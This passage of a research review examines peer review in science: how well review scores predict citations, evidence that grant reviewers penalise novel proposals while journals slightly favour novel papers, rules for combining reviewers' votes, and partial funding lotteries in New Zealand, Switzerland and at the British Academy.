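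Because of this noise, a low correlation between scores and citations could mean that either one is a poor measure of merit. Suppose NIH's reviewers are as accurate as their agreement allows, so that average scores correlate at 0.77 with merit. If citations correlate at only 0.25 with merit and are otherwise unrelated to the scores, then scores and citations will correlate at 0.77 × 0.25, or 0.19. That is about what the NIH data imply after the correction for range. The result would be the same if citations correlated at 0.77 with merit and scores at 0.25.

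Citations can also make reviewers look more accurate than they are. Acceptance and funding both attract attention, so a favorable decision itself produces some of the later citations. Comparing only accepted papers, or only funded grants, removes much of this effect. It doesn't remove errors that reviewers share with the researchers who cite the work, since both groups belong to the same field. If both favor fashionable topics or well-known authors, scores will predict citations whether or not the work is good.

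Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, found that when reviewers rated two economics papers equally, the paper by the more prolific author got more citations. Reviewers may have demanded more of prolific authors, or other economists may have cited them too much. To test the second explanation, Card and DellaVigna asked specialists to compare matched pairs of papers and judge how many citations each deserved. They found no sign that prolific authors were over-cited, but the specialists came from the same field and may have shared its tastes.

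Reviewers may not be trying to predict citations. Clancy describes a study by Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016) that found no significant relationship between review scores and later citations for 167 articles in the *American Sociological Review*. In a sample of the reviews, none discussed how often people would cite the paper, and most comments gave general impressions, assessed the argument or made specific criticisms. Reviewers might judge well whether an argument is sound and still predict citations badly. To test this, researchers would have to compare scores with whether the findings held up, which none of these studies of grants, conferences and journals did.

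## Are reviewers biased against novel work?

Grant reviewers seem to give lower scores to very novel proposals, while journals accept novel papers slightly more often than conventional ones. If reviewers do undervalue new ideas, they share the error, so adding more reviewers won't remove it. But very novel projects may also be worse on average, and nobody has a direct way to measure how novel a project is.

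### Measuring novelty

Most researchers treat a new idea as a new combination of old ones and look for unusual pairs. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) call a paper novel if it cites two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and more novel if those journals have little in common. Only 11 percent of the papers they studied, all from 2001, cited such a pair. A looser version counts pairs that are rarer than random citing would produce, even if they are not new. For medical proposals, researchers can use the standard keywords that librarians assign to a text and calculate the share of keyword pairs that have never appeared together in a published paper.

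These measures can miss the novelty of work that overturns an accepted theory using familiar methods and the usual literature. They can also give a high score to an unusual but pointless combination. Reviewers' own ratings of originality could capture the novelty of the idea itself, but a reviewer who dislikes a proposal may also rate it as unoriginal. Similarly, the Marie Curie reviewers' scores on different criteria were correlated.

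Novelty is also different from risk. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) gives the example of Marshall and Warren's 1984 proposal that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The proposal contradicted decades of medical opinion but was fairly straightforward to test.

### Evidence from grant proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes the closest thing to an experiment, a competition at a US medical school for research ideas on endocrine disease. The researchers helped run the competition and randomly assigned each of 142 evaluators 15 of the 150 proposals. The evaluators did not know who the applicants or the other evaluators were, and scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. Using keyword pairs to measure novelty, the researchers estimated that the most novel proposal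 would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64). That difference is about one standard deviation of all the scores. However, a little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

Random assignment doesn't show that novelty caused the lower scores, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. Boudreau and colleagues instead adjusted for the proposal's topic and length and the applicant's publication record, among other things. They had this information only for applicants from the host university, which left 689 scores. With about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, so perhaps ten very novel ones account for most of the penalty. The researchers also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. Doubts about feasibility seem to explain only a minority of the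 penalty, according to an earlier version of the paper.

Random assignment does support their other main finding, that evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about 1 point lower than those whose research was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts in a proposal's area notice more of its faults, while its merits are easier for everyone to see. The penalty for novelty did not clearly depend on how close the evaluator's research was to the proposal, so this finding doesn't mean that experts are especially hard on unfamiliar work.

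Evaluators also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. They seem to have shared the same doubts. (An AI system's finding in unfamiliar terms might meet the same reaction.)

The European Research Council's panels were less likely to fund applicants who had recently published highly novel work, even though the EU set up the council in 2007 to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) analyzed 8,717 applications to the council from 2007 to 2013. It counted a paper as highly novel if it was in the top 1 percent of its field by the journal-pair measure, and looked for such papers in the five years before each application. The penalty for novelty was larger for early-career researchers, and it applied even to applicants who also had a paper among the most-cited 1 percent in their field.

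Veugelers and colleagues had no access to the proposals or scores, so they could judge only the applicants' past work. Someone with an unusual publication record may have proposed an ordinary project. The panels may also have reacted to the record itself. Each panel screened 100 to 200 applications in the first round, and members may have relied on citation counts and journal prestige, on which novel work tends to do worse. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), the journal version of the study, has "novel" in its title where the earlier version had "risky".

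Winning a European Research Council (ERC) grant did not clearly make established researchers' later work more novel. Early-career winners did publish more novel work than applicants rejected in the final round, but partly because the rejected applicants cut back on novel work. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that risky research goes unrewarded. Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz, in *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?*, also found that ERC funding does not increase novelty.

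Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 periods of NIH R01 funding between 1980 and 2015 to see whether NIH renewed the grants. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers from the initial grant. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth.

| Measure of risk | Difference in renewal rate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gap between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers | −9.5 points | −20.5% |
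| Later papers cite the work but not the sources it built on | −11.1 points | −24.4% |
| Researcher moved away from their own earlier topics | −6.9 points | −15.2% |
| Topics differ from those of other NIH grantees in the area | −4.0 points | −9.5% |

Yet novelty, measured separately, was associated with a higher renewal rate. If both results are right, NIH's reviewers like new ideas but dislike uncertain ones.

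The data allow other explanations. Azoulay and Greenblatt could see which grants NIH renewed but not who had applied for renewal. A researcher who has moved to a new topic may prefer to apply for a new grant, and the old one would then count as a failed renewal. The first measure also includes a grant's failures, which reviewers might reasonably hold against it. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some penalty for risk may be justified but argue that NIH's is too large. The penalty was bigger in novel research areas, where a funder has most to learn from taking a chance. Among renewed grants, patents also cited papers from the riskier ones more often, as one would expect if riskier grants had to be better to win renewal.

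### Evidence from finished papers

Wang and colleagues followed more than a million papers for 14 years after publication. Compared with similar papers whose references contained no new journal pairs, highly novel papers had 40 percent higher odds of becoming one of the most-cited 1 percent in their field. Their chance was roughly 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent, so hardly any novel papers become hits. The citation counts of highly novel papers also varied about 15 percent more.

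Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first three years, and moved ahead only from the fourth. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to move ahead. Studies that count citations over only a year or two, such as the ICML study of authors' rankings, can therefore make reviewers who dislike novelty look like good judges. Novel papers also gained their citation advantage in other fields and not necessarily in their own, while editors usually look for reviewers in a paper's own field.

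Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factor (the average number of recent citations per paper) was 18 percent lower. They take this as a sign that leading journals resist novel work. But they had data only on published papers, so they couldn't tell whether leading journals had rejected the novel ones or never received them.

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) obtained records on 27,323 submissions, including rejected manuscripts, to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 physics journals. They measured each paper's novelty by how rare the pairs of journals in its reference list were. The journals accepted 32 percent of the submissions overall. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, after adjustment for other features of the papers.

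Editors were responsible for most of this preference for novel papers, since reviewers' recommendations were not strongly related to novelty. At *Cell*, the final acceptance rate was 18.1 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of papers than for the least novel fifth, even when reviewers had been equally positive. Reviewers also disagreed no more about novel papers than about others.

Journals did not favor every kind of unusual paper, though. Teplitskiy and colleagues also measured how common a paper's typical journal pair was, and the most conventional fifth of papers had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points higher than the least conventional fifth. Papers that made a few rare combinations among many common ones were both novel and conventional, and they generally did best. Papers that drew on an unusually wide range of journals did worse.

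The study's main weakness is that it omits many rejected manuscripts. The researchers calculated novelty from published reference lists, so they had to leave out manuscripts they couldn't find in print, including about half of *Cell*'s rejected papers and most of the physics submissions. If novel papers are more likely than conventional ones to remain unpublished after a rejection, the remaining data overstate how often journals accept them. For 2,778 *Cell* submissions, the researchers also had the original manuscripts, and novelty at submission still predicted acceptance. But these were all eventually published too, so this check can't rule out the bias from missing papers.

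### Plans, fields or measures?

Differences in field probably don't explain why novel proposals fare worse than novel papers. The medical school's evaluators and the editors of *Cell* both work in the life sciences, yet the evaluators penalized novelty and the editors rewarded it. Differences in how novelty was measured could explain some of the gap, since a work that combines unusual keywords may not cite an unusual pair of journals. None of these studies applied the same measure to proposals and to the papers that came from them.

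There is also a good theoretical reason for plans and results to fare differently, even if reviewers are unbiased. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it*, Gross and Bergstrom (2021) model how each kind of review affects which questions scientists pursue. They argue that scientists value results that change their beliefs, but a reviewer of a plan has to guess what the result will be.

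For example, suppose an experiment will settle a claim completely, and reviewers value it by how many percentage points it changes their beliefs. They give an ordinary claim a 50 percent chance of being true, so the result will move them 50 points either way. They give a surprising claim only a 5 percent chance, so they will move 95 points if it is true and 5 if it is false. The change they expect is 0.05 × 95 + 0.95 × 5 = 9.5 points, so they fund the experiment on the ordinary claim.

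Suppose the applicant has private reasons to think the surprising claim is 60 percent likely. The applicant then expects testing it to move reviewers by 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 5 = 59 points, more than the ordinary experiment would. This belief won't help get a plan approved, because the reviewers don't share it. But if reviewers judge only the finished paper, the researcher can act on the belief and use the result to persuade them.

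The NIH renewals fit this explanation fairly well. Renewal applicants already have results from the first grant, and the more novel applications among them were more likely to succeed. If the explanation is right, journals should also favor surprising results, including false ones such as the arsenic paper's.

Scientists may also avoid risky projects before any reviewer sees them. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that rewards for hard work conflict with rewards for taking risks. When a project fails, other people can't easily tell whether the idea was risky or the scientist didn't try. Rewarding only success encourages scientists to work hard, but it also discourages risky projects.

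### What happens when reviewers see a low score

Panels might become more cautious when their members compare opinions. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two real competitions for medical research funding, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw a range of invented scores attributed to other reviewers, and could then change their own. Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.76 points on 8- and 9-point scales, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Evaluators who saw lower scores also wrote more about the proposal itself, often looking for weaknesses they had missed.

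The size of this asymmetry is uncertain. Evaluators who started near the top of the scale could see only lower or similar scores, and those near the bottom mostly saw higher ones. When Lane and colleagues used only scores from the middle of the scale, the changes were a nearly equal 0.63 points down and 0.56 up. When they also compared each evaluator's reactions across several proposals, the changes were 0.91 down and 0.51 up.

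Even the original figures imply a small effect on a divisive proposal. If two reviewers give it 8 and 4, and each then learns the other's score, the 8 falls to 7.24 and the 4 rises to 4.45. The average drops from 6 to about 5.85, while a proposal that got two 6s stays at 6. A 0.15-point difference can decide a close case, but it is small compared with ordinary disagreement between reviewers.

Lane and colleagues also looked at cases where the invented scores matched the real ones. In these cases, seeing the scores changed four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other. Lane and colleagues did not measure how risky the proposals were, so they can't say whether the new winners were safer. The asymmetry would hurt novel work more than other work only if reviewers disagreed more about novel work, and neither Boudreau and colleagues nor Teplitskiy and colleagues found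 that they did.

### When every reviewer has to approve

The rule for combining reviewers' opinions can also hurt risky projects. Suppose one project returns 1 for certain, while another has a 10 percent chance of returning 20 and otherwise returns nothing. The risky project returns 2 on average, twice as much as the safe one. A funder that supports 100 independent risky projects has only about a 2 percent chance of getting a lower total return than from 100 safe ones. But any single risky project will probably fail, so a reviewer who judges it by whether it will work has good reason to reject it.

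Suppose a reviewer approves a safe project 95 percent of the time, a risky one 50 percent, and a worthless one 20 percent. Three reviewers judge each proposal independently. If all three must approve, a risky project has a 12.5 percent (0.5³) chance of approval, and a safe project has an 86 percent chance. The table shows what happens when the funder receives 100 proposals of each kind. In the last column, the funder receives 300 worthless proposals instead of 100.

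| Approvals needed | Safe projects funded | Risky projects funded | Worthless projects funded | Average return per grant | Average return with 300 worthless proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 86 | 13 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| At least two | 99 | 50 | 10 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| At least one | 100 | 88 | 49 | 1.16 | 0.82 |

Requiring every reviewer to approve excludes most of the projects with the highest expected value. Funding any project that at least one reviewer supports keeps them but also admits many worthless projects, and it becomes the worst rule when worthless proposals are common. The best rule for a funder therefore depends on how many bad proposals it receives and how often reviewers like them.

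Few funders give reviewers a formal veto, but intense competition can have a similar effect. Benda and Engels cite evidence that the most prestigious journals mostly publish papers with only positive reviews. Funders more often average the scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) suggest in *Choose Your Moments* that this may be one reason funders are conservative, since novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. When they asked active biomedical researchers to choose between proposals with different sets of scores, the researchers' choices differed from those based on average scores.

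Averaging scores doesn't have to favor safe projects. Suppose ten reviewers score a safe project and a risky one by the return they foresee, and the safe project averages 1. Nine reviewers give the risky project 0, but one foresees its success and gives it 20. Its average is 2, which correctly ranks it ahead of the safe project. If the scale stops at 10, that reviewer can give only 10, and the two projects tie at 1. A capped scale keeps reviewers from showing that a project might be worth many times more than an ordinary good one.

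These calculations all assume that reviewers disagree about the risky project. If they all have the same doubt, as the evaluators at the medical school seem to have had, the project loses however their votes are counted.

### Proposed cures

The best-known remedy is to give reviewers a golden ticket that lets them rescue a proposal, but in the simulation on rejected ICLR papers this did no better than random choice. A funder might still accept poor average results in return for a rare breakthrough. Testing whether tickets lead to breakthroughs would require a trial in which reviewers hold real tickets and the funder follows the projects for long enough, which may be a decade for novel work.

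A milder option is to drop each proposal's lowest score, so that one critic can't get it rejected. The Volkswagen Foundation's trial also dropped the highest score, so proposals lost the score of their strongest supporter too. Dropping the lowest score can also mean ignoring a lone critic who is right.

Funders can also bypass outside reviewers. The US National Science Foundation once let its program officers fund risky projects on their own authority. According to Veugelers and colleagues, the officers used only a small part of the money available, although some of the projects they chose had transformative results. The Good Science Project, which writes about how agencies fund research, warns that staff may be reluctant to award grants without peer review even when official policy tells them to.

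The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder, gives researchers seven years of support and puts less weight on preliminary data. Its researchers produced more hits and more flops than similar researchers with NIH grants, as one would expect if they took more risks. But the institute also chooses its researchers differently, so we can't tell from this comparison whether longer grants cause the difference.

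Other proposals try to change what reviewers do. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching reviewers about their own limits and giving them a computed measure of each proposal's novelty. A policy brief from the Research Council of Norway recommends diverse panels, lighter workloads and teaching panel members about the bias. Unlike a new voting rule, these measures at least address doubts that reviewers share. But the European Research Council reminded panel members at an introductory meeting that its mission was high-risk research, and its panels still favored applicants without highly novel papers. A lottery among proposals that pass a first screening would stop reviewers from penalizing novelty in the final choice, but it wouldn't help proposals they had already screened out.

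## What happened when New Zealand and Switzerland funded research by lot?

Funders in both countries run partial lotteries, in which reviewers screen the proposals and some of those that pass go into a draw. Reviewers still make most of the decisions. In New Zealand's scheme, panels turned down 308 of 394 proposals between 2013 and 2019, and only 30 lost in the draw. In one Swiss call, 8 of 134 cases were decided by lot. Most of the New Zealand applicants who answered a survey accepted the draw, but there is no good evidence yet that a draw picks better or more original research than a panel would.

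### New Zealand's Explorer grants

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery to award its Explorer grants since 2013. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first major government funder to do so. Each grant pays NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) over up to two years for an idea that might transform its field, and the grants make up about 2 percent of the council's spending. The council thought a lottery suited these grants because high-risk ideas with unpredictable outcomes are hard to score and compare.

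Until at least 2019 the scheme worked as follows:

1. Applicants wrote a six-page proposal that did not identify them.
2. Three panel members each gave it a yes or a no. A yes meant that the idea could radically change what is known or open a new path, and that the team had a workable method and could make enough progress within the grant.
3. Proposals with at least two yeses became "fundable". The panel did not score or rank them.
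4. Staff gave each fundable proposal a random number in a spreadsheet, then funded them from the smallest number up until the money ran out.

| Year | Applications | Declined by panel | Lost the draw | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
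| **Total** | **394** | **308** | **30** | **56** |

In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money to fund every proposal that passed the panel, so it didn't need a draw. In the other five years, 67 proposals entered the draw, and 37 of them were funded. The panel eliminated far more applications than the draw did. It passed 22 percent of applications, and 65 percent of those were funded.

For the latest round, the council's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) kept the draw but simplified the screening. Three committee members still judged each anonymous proposal, and a majority had to agree that it met every criterion. There were now three criteria, including a new one that the research must be likely to advance Māori health. In earlier years, proposals with unanimous approval went straight into the draw, and the committee met to consider some of the others. In 2026 the committee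 did not meet, and members' separate online votes determined which proposals entered the draw. Staff also withdrew proposals outside the council's priorities, such as basic research with no route to better health.

After the draw, the council's governing body gives final approval, taking into account government priorities and the balance of its portfolio. If it rejected a proposal that had won the draw, it would reintroduce the kind of judgment the draw is meant to replace.

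The 2026 round produced at least 15 grants. Eight went to the University of Otago. The University of Auckland received seven, according to its *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas*.

On 12 November 2025 a committee of New Zealand's cabinet agreed to abolish the council and divide its work between two ministries and a new body, Research Funding New Zealand. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) published the minute in *Transitioning Health Research Funding from the Health Research Council* (2026). The change needs a new law, and in May 2026 MBIE's *A new funding strategy for the science system* still listed no plan to suspend the council's funding rounds. The reform therefore didn't stop the 2026 draw. Neither document mentions the lottery, so its future under the new body is uncertain.

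### A tie-breaker in Switzerland

The Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main research funder, draws lots only to choose between proposals that its panels can't separate. It first tried this in Postdoc.Mobility, which pays for young researchers to work abroad for up to two years. Research Professional News dates the trial to 2018–2020, while Trentacosti (2021), in *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*, dates the funder's first use of lots to 2019. By 2021 the funder had made drawing lots an option in all its schemes.

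Marco Bieri, a scientific officer at the funder, described the procedure to Trentacosti in an interview. Two panel members independently score each Postdoc.Mobility proposal. The funder accepts clearly outstanding proposals and rejects clearly uncompetitive ones without discussion, and the panel discusses and ranks the rest. A separate committee then sets the funding line and decides whether to draw lots among the proposals next to it. Staff write the proposals' numbers on slips of paper, seal the slips in opaque capsules and are filmed drawing the capsules from a transparent bowl. The funder tells applicants by letter whether lots decided their case.

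Bieri said that panels had sometimes been forced to choose between proposals near the funding line that they found virtually impossible to tell apart. He worried that members might then use irrelevant criteria, or give one criterion too much weight, just to reach a decision.

Swiss panels rarely resort to a draw. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) reports figures for the August 2019 call, which had 134 applications. The funder accepted 37 and rejected 30 without discussion. Panels discussed the other 67 and sent only 8 of them to a draw. Four of those 8 won, out of 72 applications funded in total.

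### Which proposals are too close to call?

A committee that decides by intuition which proposals are tied could introduce the same biases that the draw is meant to avoid. The Swiss funder began using a statistical ranking to identify tied proposals in 2022, according to the Center for Reproducible Science's *Rethinking the research funding allocation process*. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) explain the method, which several of them developed while working for the funder, in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*.

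They add a term for each reviewer's leniency to the simple model of scores:

score = overall average + quality of the proposal + leniency of the reviewer + error

The method is Bayesian, so it gives each proposal a range of possible qualities, with a probability for each, instead of one estimate. It uses these to calculate the probability that any proposal is better than any other. A proposal's *expected rank* is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each competitor is better, so a proposal that is certainly the best has an expected rank of 1.

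Suppose five proposals compete for three grants. The table shows the model's estimate of each proposal's quality, with an uncertainty of 0.2 points (one standard deviation).

| Proposal | Estimated quality | Expected rank | 50% credible interval | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.3 | 1.04 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 4.8 | 2.19 | 2 | 1–4 |
| C | 4.5 | 3.29 | 3–4 | 2–5 |
| D | 4.4 | 3.70 | 3–4 | 2–5 |
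| E | 4.1 | 4.77 | 5 | 3–5 |

Proposal D, for example, is almost certainly worse than A (probability 0.999). The probabilities that B, C and E are better than D are 0.921, 0.638 and 0.144. Adding all four probabilities to 1 gives 3.70.

A *credible interval* is a range of ranks that contains the proposal's true rank with a given probability, if the model is right. The 50 percent interval runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the possible ranks. The Swiss method sets a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal the budget covers (here 3.29, for proposal C). Proposals whose intervals lie entirely on the better side of the line get a grant, those entirely on the worse side are rejected, and the rest go into a draw. In this example, A and B get grants, E is rejected, and a draw between C and D decides the third grant.

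The width of the interval makes a large difference. With 95 percent intervals, only A would be guaranteed a grant, and the other four would draw lots for the remaining two. B would have an even chance of losing, although the model gives it about a 96 percent probability of belonging in the top three. Heyard and colleagues say that choosing 50 percent was a political decision, made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial.

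To show how the method would work, they applied it to the Postdoc.Mobility call of February 2020, in which five panels had discussed 79 proposals and could fund 32. Only the medicine panel and the science and engineering panel would have needed a draw, each with four proposals competing for two grants. The draws would have included 8 of the 181 proposals submitted, or about 4 percent, close to the 6 percent in the August 2019 call.

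Expected ranks are also meant to be more accurate than ranks based on simple averages. In a simulation with 50 proposals and ten panel members, where the researchers knew the true order, the typical error fell only slightly, from 2.1 places to 1.9. The simulated members were also far better judges than real ones, with a single-reviewer ICC of roughly 0.8. Correcting for leniency matters less when every member scores every proposal, since a harsh member then lowers all the scores equally. The correction helps most when members miss some votes, which the researchers imitated by deleting up to a fifth of the scores.

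A more serious limitation is that the method measures uncertainty only from disagreement within one panel. If members have similar tastes, or have converged in discussion as the NIH panels did, the intervals will be too narrow. The method can identify ties that one panel couldn't break, but it misses cases in which a second panel would have chosen differently, which are probably much more common.

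### How much information does a draw throw away?

The most common objection to lotteries is that they ignore the some information that reviewers' scores contain. Wang's study supports this, because the best-scoring papers did better than papers drawn by lottery. But that lottery included every eligible rejected paper, however bad its reviews. Wang notes that funders usually draw only from proposals that have passed a quality threshold.

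How much quality is lost by funding proposals by lot depends on how much the proposals in the draw differ in quality. The table uses the earlier model of NIH's reviews, in which average scores correlate at 0.77 with quality and 18 percent of applications win. The last column gives the winners' average quality, in standard deviations above the average application.

| Rule | Share of grants decided by chance | Average quality of winners |
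|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 18% by score | None | 1.12 |
| Fund the top 15%, draw for the rest among the next 6% | One-sixth | 1.11 |
| Fund the top 10%, draw for the rest among the next 16% | Four-ninths | 1.07 |
| Draw for every grant among the top 36% | All | 0.80 |
| Draw for every grant among all applications | All | 0 |

A narrow draw around the funding line barely lowers the winners' average quality. If the funder accepts the best proposals outright and excludes the weak ones, average quality falls by only about 5 percent, even when chance decides nearly half of the grants. If the funder instead awards every grant by lot among twice as many proposals as it can fund, average quality falls by 29 percent. These losses would be smaller if the scores were less valid. If half of what reviewers agree on had nothing to do with merit, every figure above zero in the last column would shrink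 by about 30 percent, and so would the gaps between them.

So a draw loses little when its proposals have nearly the same expected quality, either because their scores are close or because the scores are almost unrelated to merit. In the five-proposal example, a draw between C and D loses 0.05 points on average compared with funding C, and the draw among B, C, D and E loses 0.2 points per grant.

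The New Zealand scheme is more exposed to the objection than the Swiss one because it can't fund a standout proposal directly. A panel member who considers one idea brilliant and another barely good enough has to give both the same yes. By the same kind of calculation, funding the top-ranked proposals from 2013 to 2019 would have captured about 17 percent more of the possible gain in scores, if the panels could have ranked the proposals they passed as well as they screened them. The loss is limited because most of the proposals that passed were funded anyway. One applicant asked in the survey why the council didn't use the ranking. Perhaps the best answer is that reviewers are especially unreliable at ranking strong proposals and may be worse at ranking untested ideas, but nobody has checked this for the Explorer grants.

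### What applicants think, and whether a lucky winner loses prestige

Liu and colleagues, some of whom worked for the New Zealand council, invited all 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019 to take a survey, and 126 replied. Of these, 63 percent considered a draw acceptable for Explorer grants, 25 percent did not, and the rest were unsure. For other kinds of grants, 40 percent favored using a draw and 37 percent opposed it.

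These figures probably overstate support, because winners were more likely both to reply and to approve. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 61 percent of winners replied, compared with 24 percent of those the panel had declined. Of those who replied, 78 percent of winners and 44 percent of declined applicants accepted the draw. If the people in each group who didn't reply had the same views as those who did, overall support was about 55 percent. Applicants in the 2019 round answered before they knew their results, and 74 percent of the 50 who replied were in favor.

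Applicants who passed the panel but lost the draw have the most reason to complain. Only five of them replied, and three of those five accepted the method.

Several respondents supported a draw only if the proposals in it were of equal merit, and ten suggested funding standout proposals directly and using lots for the remaining good ones, which is close to the Swiss design. In Switzerland, according to Bieri, no applicant objected to random selection as such, though some asked technical questions. Panel members were more doubtful at first, and some people worried that it would harm the funder's reputation.

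Researchers cite grants as evidence of their ability when they apply for jobs and promotions, so a grant won by lot might count for less. None of these studies followed winners' careers to check. In Switzerland this could affect few people, since only 4 of the 72 winners in the 2019 call were chosen by lot. In New Zealand every winner goes through the same draw, but universities still seem to treat the grants as honors. Auckland and Otago both announced their 2026 winners without mentioning the draw.

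A loss of prestige would not obviously be unfair, either. If a panel can't tell two proposals apart, the one it happens to choose gets credit that the other deserved equally. Both funders tell applicants who lose a draw that their work was good enough to fund. Researchers could put that on a CV, unlike an ordinary rejection, though its value depends on whether employers care.

### Did winning make researchers more productive?

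Random selection lets a funder compare funded and unfunded researchers who differ only by luck. In an ordinary competition, the winners are usually stronger to begin with, so their later success doesn't show what the funding achieved.

Researchers at the University of Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre and elsewhere followed 88 winners and losers of the Explorer grant lottery for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers (95 percent credible interval 0.67 to 1.39) and were cited at 1.06 times the rate (0.79 to 1.43).

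The study therefore found no clear effect of funding, but it was too small to rule out a large one. The results are compatible with winners publishing a third less than losers or nearly 40 percent more. Less than four years is also a short time to judge research meant to transform a field, because highly novel papers tend to be cited late. Some losers may have found money elsewhere, which would make the two groups more alike.

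Winners and losers had passed the same screening and entered the same draw, so comparing them can only measure what a grant does for the person who gets it, not whether lotteries pick good research. To learn how much information the draw discards, the council would need rankings of the fundable proposals, which its panels never made.

### Does it save time and money?

In the New Zealand survey, 75 percent of respondents said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent on proposals, and only 16 percent said they spent less. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because applicants still had to persuade a panel first. Supporters of lotteries had expected applicants to spend less time once they knew that luck would play a part.

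Applicants estimated that an Explorer application took a median of 10 days, compared with 22 working days for the Australian proposals that Graves and colleagues studied. But the difference may not be due to the draw, because the Explorer form is only six pages long and the grants are small. The shorter form may not explain it either, because shortening a different Australian application form didn't reduce the time people spent. Liu and colleagues suggest that most of the work goes into developing the idea.

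The Swiss funder instead tested a way to save reviewers' time. Bieri and colleagues simulated a procedure without panel meetings on the 134 applications from the August 2019 call. It ranked proposals by their average reviewer score and drew lots when the funding line fell among proposals with identical averages. They ran the simulation with the two panel members' original scores, then again with a third score from an outside expert added. The table shows how often the result matched the official decision.

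| Scores used | All 134 applications | The 67 that panels had discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Two panel members | 86.6% | 73.1% |
| Two panel members and an outside expert | 80.6% | 64.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 50% |

Bieri and colleagues call the agreement of over 80 percent remarkable, because separate panels in earlier studies had agreed on only 65 to 83 percent of decisions. But those panels were independent, whereas the two Swiss procedures relied on the same two reviewers. Those reviewers' scores had also decided which applications the funder accepted or rejected without discussion, so near-perfect agreement on these was almost guaranteed. The last column is the better test. With the outside expert included, the simplified procedure agreed with the panels only slightly more often than a coin toss would have. Some of the disagreement came from the random draws.

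This doesn't show that the panels were right where the two methods differed. If their discussions added little accuracy, as several studies of other funders suggest, skipping them would have done little harm. It would have saved 31 hours of meetings and about US$91,000 over the two calls in 2019, or 55 percent of the evaluation cost. Applicants would also have had their answers at least a month sooner.

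Nearly all of these savings come from canceling the meetings, not from drawing lots. Canceling the meetings leads to more draws because averages of two or three whole-number scores often tie. The simplified procedure would have sent 23 applications to a draw with two reviewers and 19 with three, compared with 8 under the official procedure.

### Who applies, and who wins?

A draw can't favor men, famous universities or friends of the panel. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the UK, hoped that drawing lots would make its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 fairer. Since 2022, expert assessors have screened proposals for quality, and the Academy has then drawn lots among those that pass (*‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial*, 2023).

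After four rounds, the non-white share had risen from 25 to 35 percent among applicants and from 19 to 34 percent among winners, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*.

The non-white share of winners rose by 15 points because non-white researchers made up more of the applicants and their chances of winning moved closer to those of white applicants. Before the trial, a non-white applicant was about 70 percent as likely to win as a white one. During the trial, the figure was about 96 percent. If only the mix of applicants had changed, non-white researchers would have won about 27 percent of the grants, so somewhat more than half of the rise came from the change in who applied.

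A draw gives every proposal in it the same chance, so the winners should roughly mirror the proposals that passed screening. The second change therefore implies that the assessors passed white and non-white applicants at similar rates. Deciding whether a proposal is good enough may leave less room for bias than ranking the good ones, though applicants' proposals may also have changed.

These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, so other events in the same years could have contributed. The British Academy's results are also interim, and it has asked two outside researchers who co-authored the New Zealand survey, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, to analyze them. In autumn 2024, the academy extended the trial to a second program, for early-career researchers. One of the trial's aims was to reduce the burden on assessors, but attracting more applicants could increase it, because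 assessors still have to read every proposal.

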